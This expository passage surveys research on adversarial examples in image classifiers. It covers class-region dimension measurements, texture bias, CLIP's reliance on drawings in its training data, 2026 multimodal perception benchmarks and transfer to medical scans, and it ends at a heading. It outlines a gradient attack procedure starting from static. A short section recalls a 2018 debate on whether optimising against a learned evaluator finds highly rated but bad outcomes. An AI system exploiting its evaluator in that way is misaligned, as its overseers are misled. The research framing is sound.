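Attackers can also optimise images against models that take both images and text. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested whether such models resist attacks better when they do more computation before answering. The extra computation helped when the attacked image's contents were close enough to the model's training data. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, smaller than in the main experiments, even models without adversarial training benefited. After a small amount of adversarial fine-tuning, extra computation also helped against stronger attacks. These results fit the view that distance from the training data makes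 attacks effective.

### A 2018 disagreement about capacity and data

In 2018, the AI risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about whether adversarial training could eventually succeed. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes both. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to keep producing "weird squiggles", irregularities in what a network learns, that a powerful enough search could find. He didn't think any realistic amount of computing power would remove them. Christiano's best guess was that classifying every small variation of an image correctly takes a larger network, and therefore more data, than classifying most images correctly. He thought adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data.

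The researchers treated image classifiers as a test case for a broader problem. If people train an AI system to recognise good outcomes and then use it to search for the best one, the search may find an outcome that the system rates highly but that isn't good.

Looking back from 2024, the essay sides cautiously with Christiano, mainly because of the experiments by Gaziv and colleagues. The scaling results also support him, since larger networks and more data make classifiers more robust. But the estimated computation required, 10^30 operations for pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, is closer to what Yudkowsky expected, though better methods could reduce it. No published classifier yet meets the standard they were arguing about, even for the small changes to an image that researchers test.

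A reader's comment on the essay raises a problem that more capacity or data would not solve. Adversarial training requires someone to specify which changes an attacker may make and to know the correct label after each one. Researchers assume that small changes to a photograph leave its label the same. This assumption already fails for some CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8/255, where Bartoldson and colleagues found 727 invalid images.

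## Measuring how much of image space a network assigns to one class

Adversarial training controls a network's output only close to its training images. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026), Alessandro Salvatore, Stanislav Fort and Surya Ganguli studied the rest of pixel space by measuring the spread of the images that a network confidently assigns to one class. They consider this spread the basic cause of adversarial images. If the images a network classifies as cats extend in nearly every direction through pixel space, some of them must be close to any photograph of a dog.

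### Sampling a perceptual manifold

Salvatore and colleagues call the set of images a network confidently assigns to a class its perceptual manifold for that class. For class c, it contains every image x, with pixel values between 0 and 1, for which

p(c | x) > 0.9

where p is the probability that the network gives to the class. The set for "cat" contains photographs of cats that the network is sure about, along with any fooling image or adversarial image that it labels "cat" with the same confidence.

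The word "manifold" is used loosely here. Every image in the set has a small ball of other members around it, as adversarial images do, so the set strictly has as many dimensions as pixel space, whatever the network. The researchers instead measured how evenly a sample of the set's members is spread over the available directions.

They collected each sample image in four steps:

1. Start from static, with every pixel value drawn at random between 0 and 1.
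2. Compute the gradient of log p(c | x) with respect to the pixels, and move the image a small step in that direction.
3. Set any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probability exceeds 0.9, then keep the image.

This is an ordinary many-step attack that starts from static and has no perturbation budget. The researchers ran it about a million times per class. On some robust networks, the search succeeded only with added noise or momentum, and for two combinations of network and class it never succeeded.

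### The participation ratio

The main measure of spread is the participation ratio. It starts from the covariance matrix C of the sampled images, which records how much each pixel value varies and how the values vary together. The eigenvalues λ of this matrix are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions, chosen so that variation along one is uncorrelated with variation along the others. The participation ratio is

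tr(C)² / tr(C²) = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

Suppose the images vary along three directions with variances 4, 4 and 0. The ratio, which is the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of their squares, is 8²/(16 + 16) = 2, the number of directions in which the images vary. If the third variance rises from 0 to 1, the ratio becomes 9²/33, or about 2.45, so the weaker direction adds less than half a direction to the count. One large variance can also keep the ratio far below the number of directions. With one variance of 100 and 99 variances of 1, the images vary in 100 directions, but the ratio is only 3.9.

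*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes the ratio as a soft count that can't exceed the number of directions with any variance. It cites earlier work in which the strongest directions, equal in number to the ratio, typically held 70–80% of the variance. Photographs have a low ratio because a few coarse properties, such as overall brightness and broad shading, account for much of their variation.

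### Nearly every dimension

The table compares photographs of a class with the images that a network assigns to it. The estimates in the last two columns come from TwoNN, the method based on nearest-neighbour distances. For the networks, they are lower bounds.

| Network | Pixel values | Photographs, participation ratio | Network, participation ratio | Photographs, TwoNN | Network, TwoNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
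| Undefended CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | 10 | 3,060 | 20 | 500 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | 10–11 | 2,650 | 21–23 | 412–420 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | 20 | over 130,000 | not measured | not measured |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | 20 | over 135,000 | 45 | 3,450 |

The CIFAR-10 network classified 94.8% of clean test images correctly and none under attack. For ImageNet, the researchers lowered the confidence threshold to 0.8.

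The model CLIP scores how well an image matches a piece of text and has no fixed classes, so Salvatore and colleagues collected images whose similarity to a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom" was at least 0.6 out of a maximum of 1. Real photographs usually score about 0.3 against simple descriptions, and static about 0.25, so the threshold probably excludes nearly all real photographs of bedrooms. A string of random letters gave the same dimensions as the meaningful phrases, and the sampled images looked like static in both cases.

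The researchers call the gap between 3,060 and 10 dimensions "exponential misalignment", because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. They take it to mean that a network classifies as cats exponentially many images that no person would call cats.

### Robust networks have lower dimensions

If the high dimension of class regions causes adversarial images, robust networks should have lower-dimensional regions. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, ranging from undefended networks to the most robust that adversarial training has produced. As robust accuracy rose, the participation ratio, averaged over the ten classes, fell from about 3,060 to about 250, and TwoNN estimates fell to about 150. ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

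Even the most robust networks were therefore far from the figure of 10 for photographs. But individual classes differed widely, and only the lowest-dimensional ones produced sampled images that people could recognise. A network with 71.1% robust accuracy gave a recognisable horse, dog and deer, from regions with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80, but nearly all the other samples still looked like noise.

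The relationship is weaker in the middle of the range. A network with 43.2% robust accuracy had participation ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. Evidently, a network can become considerably more robust while some of its class regions still spread over almost every direction.

A region can have a lower dimension without having the shape of the photographs. The researchers compared the directions that account for 90% of the variation in photographs of a class with the same number of leading directions in the network's region. The overlap was about what chance would give for undefended networks, and only slightly higher for the most robust ones.

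### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why a high-dimensional region would be close to everything. The model treats the region as a filled d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a D-dimensional pixel space. A random image and the ellipsoid's centre are both drawn uniformly, so their difference in each coordinate has a variance of 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6.

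The squared distance from the image to the ellipsoid then has two parts. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d directions, so nothing reduces the gap there, and these directions contribute (D − d)/6 on average. Within the ellipsoid's own d directions, the image is about √(d/6) from the centre. Treating the ellipsoid as a ball of radius R, the remaining gap is √(d/6) − R, or zero if the image is inside. The expected squared distance is therefore about

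(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The researchers drew these radii uniformly between 6 and 30, which gives R² = (6² + 6 × 30 + 30²)/3 = 372 and R = 19.3. For the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the formula gives these values:

| Dimensions of the region, d | Part outside its directions | Part within its directions | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
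| 20 | 509 | 0 | 509 |
| 1,000 | 345 | 0 | 345 |
| 2,232 | 140 | 0 | 140 |
| 3,060 | 2 | 11 | 13 |
| 3,072 | 0 | 11 | 11 |

Two random images have an expected squared distance of 512, so a 20-dimensional region is almost as far away as another random image.

For a full-dimensional region, however, the paper's text gives a squared distance of about 50, while the formula gives 11. The formula averages the ellipsoid's radii to treat it as a ball, which ignores that a random image lies outside the ellipsoid mostly along its short axes. Solving for the nearest point on the ellipsoid itself gives about 52, so the text's figure looks right and the formula's is too low.

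Either figure supports the trend, but neither matches the size of real attacks. Squared distances of 50 and 11 correspond to distances of about 7 and 3.3, both larger than the usual CIFAR-10 budgets allow.

In this model, high dimension brings a region close to everything only if the region is also wide. A full-dimensional ball of radius 1 would be at a squared distance of (22.6 − 1)², or about 468, nearly as far as the 20-dimensional ellipsoid.

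In real networks, the researchers measured how far the search moved each random image to reach the region. The average squared distance was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional regions and fell towards zero for the highest-dimensional ones. These are upper bounds on the distance to the region, since the search may not find the nearest point. Starting from photographs instead of random images gave slightly shorter distances that rose and fell with those from random images, at least for the "truck" class.

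### What the starting noise contributes

The sampled images all began as random noise, which varies equally in every direction, and for undefended networks the search moved them only a short way. Their high dimension may therefore come largely from the starting points. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes the same effect in measurements on language models, where evenly spread noise raises the participation ratio towards the ambient dimension.

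One can estimate what pure static would score without any network. Chun and colleagues show that a sample of N points gives a participation ratio of roughly

1 / (1/N + 1/d)

when the true value is d. For a million static images with 3,072 values each, that is 3,063. For 150,528 values, it is about 130,800. The measured values for undefended networks were about 3,060 and over 130,000. CLIP's value of over 135,000 is slightly more than a million independent images should be able to give, so that estimate either used more images or is a little too high.

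The TwoNN measurements are also close to the values expected for static. Among images of static, the squared distances from one image to the others roughly follow a bell curve with mean D/6 and variance D/30, and the nearest of a million images is about 4.7 standard deviations below the mean. The rate at which further neighbours appear at that distance implies a TwoNN estimate of about 460 for small images and 3,500 for full-size ones. The measured lower bounds were 500 for the undefended CIFAR-10 network and 3,450 for full-size CLIP.

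The undefended networks' samples also varied almost equally strongly at every spatial scale, as static does. In photographs, coarse variation is much stronger than fine variation. So for these networks, both measures give roughly the values they would give for the starting static alone.

The TwoNN estimate also depends on the starting images. If each run began with a single flat colour chosen at random, the starting images would differ only in their red, green and blue values, and a search without random steps would turn them into a set with at most three intrinsic dimensions. TwoNN would then give a far smaller estimate, even though the network and the region it assigns to the class would be the same.

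The result is still correct, because the million images do belong to the region and it therefore extends in every direction. The more informative finding is that the search could start from almost any static image and reach a chosen class after a small change. For undefended networks, the dimension adds little to that finding. The random letters fit this reading, since using the same static produced the same score.

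For small CLIP images and robust networks, however, the participation ratio is clearly below that of static, so the search must have altered the images enough to change how they vary.

### High dimension without much volume

A region's high dimension also doesn't show that it has a large volume. A network can't assign an image a probability above 0.9 for two classes at once, so the ten regions don't overlap, and on average each holds at most a tenth of image space. Salvatore and colleagues' statement that a 3,060-dimensional region fills nearly all of image space therefore can't be literally true.

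A network may assign only a tiny fraction of image space to one class with high confidence. The simplest example is a two-class classifier whose score is a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values, with weights of size 0.01 and random signs, shifted so that a uniformly grey image scores zero. It gives the first class a probability above 0.9 when the score exceeds 2.2. Each pixel in an image of random static has a standard deviation of 0.29, so the scores of such images have a standard deviation of √3,072 × 0.01 × 0.29, or 0.16. A score of 2.2 is therefore almost 14 standard deviations above the average, and fewer than one static image in 10^42 exceeds it.

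The sampling procedure would still work every time. Moving each pixel value by about 0.07 in the direction given by the sign of its weight raises the score by 2.2. Every image moves by nearly the same amount in the same direction, so the samples remain as spread out as before, and a million of them would score about 3,060.

A linear classifier would thus produce the same measurement as the undefended network, because its region for the class could be close to nearly every image and contain almost none of them. Many small effects add up here, as in the linear explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues. The measurement fits that explanation at least as well as it fits the idea that the region has an enormous volume.

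### How large is the human set?

The figure of 10 or 20 dimensions is also a problem for the comparison, because it describes photographs in a collection, not everything that people would call a cat. People still see the cat when any pixel changes slightly in any direction, so the set of images they would call a cat strictly has all 3,072 dimensions too.

Adding small random noise to a set of images changes its participation ratio very little. For example, if CIFAR-10 photographs of one class have a standard deviation of 0.25 per pixel value and a participation ratio of 10, adding random noise with a typical size of 8/255 raises the ratio only to 10.3. The increase is small because the noise has much less variance than the photographs.

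Larger changes to the images affect the participation ratio more. Suppose we shrink ImageNet photographs of cats to 112 by 112 pixels and place each in the middle of a 224 by 224 field of static. People would easily recognise the cats. If the photographs have a participation ratio of 20 and the same standard deviation of 0.25, the combined images have a ratio of about 500. The set of images that people recognise as cats also includes drawings, cats in odd colours and half-hidden cats.

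So 20 is much too low for the human concept. But 500 is still far below 130,000, and people don't see cats in pure static. Nobody has measured the human set with the procedure used on networks, which would require knowing how a viewer's answer changes with each pixel.

### An earlier measurement with the opposite trend

*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) measured the same regions without relying on the spread of the starting points. Fort and Ganguli also worked on the 2026 study.

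Their method relies on how the dimensions of flat shapes determine whether they intersect. In three-dimensional space, two random lines almost always miss each other, but a random line and a random plane almost always cross. In general, flat shapes with a and b dimensions meet in D-dimensional space if a + b is at least D. The researchers took a training image from another class, chose d random directions, and moved only in those directions to search for an image that the network confidently assigned to the target class. If the search starts to succeed reliably at d dimensions, the region of such images has an effective dimension of about D − d.

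For a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, all ten classes had effective dimensions above 3,000 out of 3,072. Starting from other kinds of image, including photographs, made no difference, which answers part of the objection about static. But a linear classifier would again score close to the maximum, because any line that isn't parallel to its boundary eventually crosses it. The method mainly shows that a search confined to a few dozen random directions can reach every class.

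The trends across networks were the opposite of those found in 2026. Regions had higher dimension in networks that were wider, were trained on more images, or coped better with random noise and with 15 common kinds of image damage. Training on random labels, which makes a network useless on new images, lowered the dimension. Yet *Multi-attacks* found that networks trained on random labels were easier to fool with a single change that works on many images at once.

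The two sets of results can both be true. In 2022 Fort and colleagues compared networks by their resistance to random damage, whereas the 2026 comparison used worst-case attacks and included adversarially trained networks. A wide region for "cat" could help a damaged photograph of a cat keep its label, but it could also make the region easier to reach from a photograph of a dog. The direction of the trend depends on the measure and the kind of robustness, so low dimension isn't a general sign of a robust network.

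### Does low dimension make a network robust?

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a network can't be robust unless the dimension of its regions falls towards that of human concepts. Their evidence is a correlation across 18 networks, but adversarial training could produce both the robustness and the low dimension. A network that ignores small changes to photographs will probably require larger changes to static as well. The search then has to produce broad, visible patterns, which concentrate the variation in fewer directions. In that case, low dimension would be a by-product of robustness.

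The same reasoning weakens their argument against non-robust features. They object that robust networks compress the whole region rather than just ignoring particular faint patterns. But a search that can't use faint patterns must use strong ones, which would also lower the participation ratio.

The participation ratio can fall sharply without any loss of the original spread. Uniform static has a total variance of 256 over 3,072 directions. Adding patterns with a total variance of 61, confined to ten directions, lowers the ratio from 3,072 to 250. The most robust networks' average of 250 therefore doesn't imply that their regions have collapsed to 250 directions. The fall in the TwoNN estimates to about 150 is better evidence of compression, because adding a few strong patterns affects nearest-neighbour distances less.

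The fixed threshold of 0.9 also complicates the comparison, because undefended networks often give correctly classified photographs a probability of 95% or more, while robust networks typically give them only 60–70%. The threshold therefore excludes most real photographs for robust networks, and the search has to find images that these networks classify more confidently than ordinary photographs. This stricter requirement may explain some of the difference in dimension. Setting the threshold at each network's usual confidence on photographs would show how much.

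Changing a network's geometry directly would better test whether geometry affects robustness. Geyer et al. (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks so that their gradients lined up with selected main directions of variation in the data, which improved robustness against gradient-based attacks. This supports the view that geometry matters, but the training changed the direction of the gradients, not specifically the dimension of the regions. Defences can also resist gradient-based attacks merely by making gradients less useful, as the early purifiers did.

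A more direct experiment would use Hein and colleagues' method of training networks to be unsure about static. This should push the class regions away from random images without training on any adversarial photographs. If it lowered the measured dimension but left robust accuracy near zero, low dimension alone would not be enough for robustness.

### From pockets to vast regions

Measurements of adversarial directions around photographs had already suggested that adversarial images occupy broad regions rather than the rare pockets that Szegedy and colleagues proposed. The experiments that start from static extend this finding to the rest of pixel space, because a short search from almost any random image reaches any class the attacker chooses.

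Such regions can be broad and still contain almost no random images, as in the linear example, where the region is one whole side of a flat boundary rather than a pocket.

Even a region this small is vast compared with the set of photographs. Guth and colleagues estimate that, for small grey pictures, about one in 10^4,680 possible pixel grids is a natural image. A class region holding one in 10^42 grids would therefore contain more than 10^4,600 grids for every natural image. Almost every image that a network would confidently classify as a cat is thus one that no camera would produce.

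This measurement supports the part of the off-manifold argument about training, because training examples constrain the network on only a vanishing fraction of the images it labels. It doesn't show which way an attack moves from a particular photograph, because we can't infer from the number of images in a region whether the nearest one lies along the natural-image manifold or away from it.

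## An image-and-text model trained without drawings

The adversarial and fooling images discussed so far all came from searches for images that would fool a network. According to the off-manifold argument, pretrained networks also do badly on ordinary drawings because they were trained only on photographs. One can test this by training the same network with and without drawings and comparing the two versions on new drawings. Researchers first ran this test with tens of millions of images in 2024.

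### Texture and shape

Networks trained on ImageNet were poor at recognising sketches. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) showed 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds to four such networks and a group of people. The networks and the people both recognised nearly all the objects, in colour and in grey. When the researchers filled in each object with solid black, the networks did much worse than people. The difference was even larger when the researchers kept only the edges.

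Silhouettes and edge drawings have little or no texture, but they also look unlike anything in ImageNet, and either difference could explain the errors. Geirhos and colleagues therefore made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They counted only answers that matched either the shape or the texture. People chose the shape 95.9% of the time, and a ResNet-50 chose it only 22.1% of the time. The other three networks chose it between 17% and 43% of the time.

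Texture is enough to do well on ImageNet. A network limited to 9-by-9-pixel patches, too small to show the outline of most objects, had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of the photographs. To make texture useless, the researchers repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images classified by shape rather than texture 81% of the time, so the design can learn shapes when texture doesn't help.

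Transfer worked much better from repainted images to photographs than in the other direction. The ResNet-50 trained on photographs had the right label in its top five for 92.9% of new photographs but only 16.4% of repainted images. The one trained only on repainted images had the right label in its top five for 79.0% of new repainted images and 82.6% of photographs.

Unfamiliarity alone probably does not explain the failures, because the network trained on repainted images did not struggle with photographs. A more likely explanation is that shape is a useful clue in both collections and texture in only one. Unfamiliarity may still matter, because the repainted images drew on 79,434 paintings and are more varied than photographs, so photographs may fall within the range of what that network had seen.

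These results come from convolutional networks, and newer designs may handle texture differently. De Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026), in *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, compared one convolutional network with three vision transformers. The transformers' internal representations better predicted how well 51 people could tell types of texture apart. But the study didn't test whether transformers rely more on texture than on shape, and the four networks also had different training objectives.

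### CLIP's apparent success

The problem with drawings seemed to shrink in 2021 with CLIP, the same model that matched static to phrases in the measurements of perceptual manifolds. CLIP trains on images from the web and their accompanying text, learning to pick the right text for each image from 32,768 candidates. To use it as a classifier, one writes a description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and takes the description that best matches the image.

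OpenAI's announcement of CLIP reported that the model matched the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled examples. Networks trained on ImageNet lose a lot of accuracy on unusual test collections, and CLIP reduced this loss by up to 75%. People later commonly assumed that CLIP could handle styles of image it had never seen.

However, the same announcement reported that CLIP classified only 88% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly, compared with 99.75% for people, so it made 48 times as many errors. OpenAI gave this as an example of poor generalisation to images that the training data didn't cover. CLIP might then do well on sketches simply because the web contains so many of them.

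### Separating photographs from drawings

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, set out to measure how much of CLIP's success came from drawings in its training data. In earlier work, some of the same researchers had removed training images that closely resembled the test images, including sketches, and CLIP still did well. But at least 6.4% of the 187 million remaining images, or about 12 million, were drawings, paintings or similar graphics.

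This time they tried to remove the whole category, in four steps:

1. Take LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, and remove near-duplicates, which leaves about 200 million.
2. Label 19,000 of these by hand. A "natural" image is a photograph or a realistic computer rendering that keeps fine texture. A "rendition" is a sketch, painting or graphic with flat or simplified texture. Anything mixed or unclear is "ambiguous".
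3. Train classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images, and make them so strict that 98% of the images they accept in a separate labelled set are right.
4. Run the classifiers on the whole collection and keep only the accepted images.

This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. The strict threshold discarded most of the collection, including more than half of the true photographs. To check the labels, two more people relabelled 3,000 images, and the majority label matched the original for 93% of them.

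An error rate of 2% would still leave about a million images in LAION-Natural that aren't clearly photographs. Any drawings among them would help a network trained on this set to recognise drawings, so the experiment may slightly understate the effect of leaving drawings out.

The researchers also cleaned the test collections, because many contained a mix of image types. For example, in a hand-labelled sample of 1,000 images from the infographics collection of one standard test, 134 were natural images.

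### What happened without drawings

Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained one of the smaller versions of CLIP from scratch on several sets of 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned tests, five of photographs and seven of renditions.

| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 36.99% | 39.58% |
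| LAION-Natural with 13 million images swapped for renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images swapped for renditions | 38.58% | 42.07% |

CLIP trained without drawings was less than half as accurate on renditions as CLIP trained on the random sample. Swapping 13 million renditions into the training set more than doubled that accuracy and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one percentage point. The CLIP model trained only on photographs did about as well on renditions as ordinary ImageNet networks with the same accuracy on ImageNet photographs, so most of CLIP's advantage on drawings came from training on drawings.

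The model trained on the random sample needed fairly few renditions. The researchers estimate that renditions make up 8% to 14% of the web collection, which would be 4.5 to 8 million images in this sample. But the sample also contained many ambiguous images, and those with some drawn elements may have helped.

Training on more photographs didn't close the gap. The researchers compared networks trained on 4, 16, 30 and 45 million photographs with networks trained on equally large random samples. On most rendition tests, the networks trained on photographs stayed about 40% as accurate as the others, while on tests with photographs they were about as accurate or more accurate.

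Photographs did help somewhat. A score of 17.81% is far above chance, which is 0.5% or less because the rendition tests have at least 200 classes. When the researchers added renditions to a fixed set of photographs, networks that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on drawings. But adding a small number of drawings improves accuracy on drawings more than adding a much larger number of photographs.

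They also looked for the mix of photographs and renditions that worked best on both kinds of image, keeping the total number of images fixed. The paper's text recommends one to three photographs per rendition, but a figure caption gives the reverse, one to three renditions per photograph. A roughly equal mix fits both ranges.

### Weak transfer, and where it comes from

There are two main reasons for caution about these results. The researchers didn't control which objects appeared in each collection, so LAION-Natural may have lacked some of the test objects as well as the drawn style. They also didn't test the largest models. They expect the result to hold for larger training sets because it was stable from 4 to 57 million images, but some versions of CLIP have trained on about two billion images, 35 times as many as in their largest set.

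In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) dealt with the first problem in a smaller experiment. They trained CLIP networks on photographs of all the test objects and varied only the other styles in the training set, keeping its size about the same. They then tested the networks on sketches of a fixed group of objects.

| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
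|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Clip art, paintings, infographics and doodles | 30.1% |
| The same styles, plus sketches of objects that were not possible answers | 36.9% |
| The same styles, plus sketches that included the test objects | 44.3% |

Training on other styles closed about 40% of the gap between the first and last rows, even though the networks had never seen a sketch. Adding sketches of unrelated objects closed about 70% of it. A network can therefore learn to recognise a sketched dog without seeing one in training, but it does better if it has seen sketched dogs.

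The choice of sketches mattered too. When Kempf and colleagues added sketches of some of the other possible answers, accuracy was 28.1%, slightly lower than the 30.1% with no sketches. They suspected that the network had learned a shortcut, treating any sketch as one of the objects sketched in its training data. Accuracy improved when the added sketches showed unrelated objects, which supports this explanation.

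Transfer to doodles failed almost completely. In one experiment, a network recognised 50.7% of doodles of objects it had seen as doodles in training, but only 1.7% of doodles of other objects. The researchers found that the internal features it used for doodles overlapped less with those it used for other styles, so learning about cats from photographs and paintings did little to help it recognise a doodled cat.

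These results support the claim that training on photographs leaves networks weak on drawings, but they give less support to the idea that this weakness has the same cause as adversarial errors. Mayilvahanan and colleagues defined renditions by their flat or simplified texture, so their test images lack the texture cues that Geirhos and colleagues found ImageNet networks rely on. A network could fail on such images because it learned the wrong cue from photographs, rather than because its output is accidental on images far from photographs.

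Swapping 13 million renditions into the training data hardly affected accuracy on photographs, whereas adversarial training clearly lowers it. If both weaknesses were just gaps in the training data, filling either gap should barely affect that accuracy. The comparison is loose, since adversarial training uses worst-case images and the rendition experiment used ordinary drawings, but it suggests that the weakness on drawings comes mostly from missing examples, while the weakness to adversarial images has some further cause.

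Adversarial images and failures on drawings may be linked in a way that doesn't depend on the manifold. Training rewards any clue that predicts the label on photographs. Some of these clues are faint patterns that an attacker can reverse, as Ilyas and colleagues found, and others are textures that drawings leave out.

### Multimodal models in 2026

Today's leading multimodal models, which answer questions about images in words, are far more capable than CLIP. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on 544 questions that most people find easy, 316 of which come with an image. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam. The questions come in groups of four similar versions, and each model answered every question six times.

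The five best models got 96% to 98% of the answers right on a single try. GPT-6.2 Astra led with 97.8%, above the 90.8% that individual people scored on the quarter of the questions they were given. The top five did less well on consistency, with an average 85.8% chance of answering all four versions correctly four times in a row.

The researchers built the test from questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be on easy questions chosen at random. But 16 of the 18 tested models came out after the researchers finished collecting questions, so they didn't select questions to defeat those models in particular.

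Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Many of the miscounts were close to the right number. People showed roughly the opposite pattern on the original, larger set of questions, where they were most accurate on those about vision and least accurate on mathematical and rule-following ones.

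The test can't show that unusual images cause these errors, because Kelly and colleagues don't compare error rates between types of image. Its pictures are mostly AI-generated, with some diagrams, screenshots and photographs. The most common errors concern where things are and how many there are, which can be hard in an ordinary photograph too. OpenAI reported in 2021 that CLIP was only slightly better than guessing at counting objects.

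Other tests from 2026 also found that perception was a weak point:

- *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) includes tasks such as counting connected regions and putting line crossings in order. In July, GPT-5.5 was the best of six models but answered only 9 of 85 questions correctly, while three people averaged 96.1%. Stronger models have come out since.
- *HumanSightBench* (2026) has 2,876 questions on 21 visual abilities. Eight models all failed on 16% of the questions in every one of three runs, and on 61.8% of the counting questions. The later addition of GPT-6 Astra brought the best score outright in 11 of the abilities.
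- *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models and attributed 53% to perception. On tasks that at least five models failed, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason.

Such shared errors could come from similar training data, but similar designs or training methods could produce them too.

### Is wider training data responsible for the progress?

CLIP's accuracy on drawings depends largely on the kind of images it is trained on. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues changed only the kind of training image, keeping the network and the number of images the same, accuracy on drawings more than doubled.

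The models in *Humanity's First Exam* don't allow such a comparison. They differ in size, design and training method as well as in data, so their scores don't isolate the effect of wider data. We can at least rule out longer reasoning as the main source of progress on visual questions. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its consistency score rose by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3.1 on vision. Most of the visual progress therefore probably comes from changes in the models themselves, which may include their training data.

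A high score also doesn't show that a model can handle a style missing from its training data. The web contains nearly every common style, so data collected from it probably includes drawings, diagrams and screenshots of all kinds. The same problem made CLIP's transfer look stronger than it was. Wider web data is less likely to help with images that are scarce online, such as many kinds of medical scan.

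## Transfer from photographs to medical scans, and from synthetic images to photographs

For medical scans, researchers usually start with a network pretrained on photographs and adapt it. This often works better than it should if networks fail on unnatural images because training never covered that part of pixel space. The same is true of pretraining on fractals or noise and then switching to photographs. In both cases, the results depend heavily on whether the adaptation can change the network's features.

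### What ImageNet added to retina images and X-rays

In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) measured how much ImageNet pretraining helps with two medical tasks: finding diabetic eye disease in about 250,000 photographs of the retina, and detecting five conditions in 223,000 chest X-rays. They trained each network once from random weights and once from ImageNet weights, updating all the weights both times. They compared the results by AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, which is 50% for guessing.

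Pretraining on ImageNet raised ResNet-50's AUC on the retina images only from 96.4% to 96.7%. Smaller convolutional networks gained almost nothing, and one with about a twentieth of ResNet-50's parameters reached 95.8%. On the X-rays, pretraining made ResNet-50 slightly better on two conditions and slightly worse on three.

Pretraining helped more when labels were scarce. With 5,000 retina images, it raised ResNet-50's AUC from 92.2% to 94.6%. A network about a third of the size improved only from 93.6% to 93.9%, so pretraining helped ResNet-50 largely because that network was too big for so few images.

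Some of the gain from pretraining came from the scale of the weights, not from features learned from photographs. For each layer, Raghu and colleagues computed the mean and variance of the pretrained weights, then drew random weights with the same mean and variance. This removes the learned features but keeps the scale, which affects how fast the network learns. With 10,000 retina images, ResNet-50 reached 93.3% from an ordinary random start, 94.4% from the rescaled random weights and 94.8% from the pretrained ones, so scale alone accounted for 1.1 of the 1.5 points gained. With 50,000 images it accounted for half of a 0.4-point gain, and with 100,000 there was almost no gain from pretraining. These differences are small and reported without error bars, so the shares are approximate.

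The features that did carry over were mostly in the lowest layers. Copying just the first pretrained layer of ResNet-50 sped up training more than adding any later group of layers did. Some of that layer's filters are Gabor filters, which look like small patches of stripes and respond to edges at a particular angle. Filling the first layer with Gabor filters computed from a formula sped up training just as much as copying the pretrained layer.

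### What a linear probe can miss

Raghu and colleagues mainly fine-tuned their networks. Many later studies instead freeze the features and train only a linear probe or a few new layers, called a head. The two procedures can lead to very different conclusions about the same network.

Suppose a scan has an overall brightness c and a fine texture t, and only the texture indicates disease. It is +1 in diseased scans and −1 in healthy ones, while brightness varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. The pretrained network has a single feature:

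f = a · c + b · t

A linear probe can only choose a threshold for f. The best threshold classifies a share Φ(b/a) of the scans correctly, where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z standard deviations. If brightness mattered much more than texture in the photographs, the network might have learned a = 1 and b = 0.01. The probe would then classify 50.4% of the scans correctly, barely better than guessing. Fine-tuning can change a and b. Raising b to 1 increases accuracy to 84%, and then halving a increases it to 98%.

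The network responded to the texture from the start, but too weakly for the probe to use, so a poor probe score doesn't show that the pretrained weights are a bad starting point. A good score after fine-tuning also doesn't show that the original features suited the new images, because the network may have learned most of the useful features from the new labels.

Fine-tuning can overfit when labels are scarce, and it can erase useful properties, as it does with the robustness gained from adversarial pretraining. But on the retina task, fine-tuning ResNet-50 on only 5,000 images worked better than freezing its features.

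### DINOv3 on medical images

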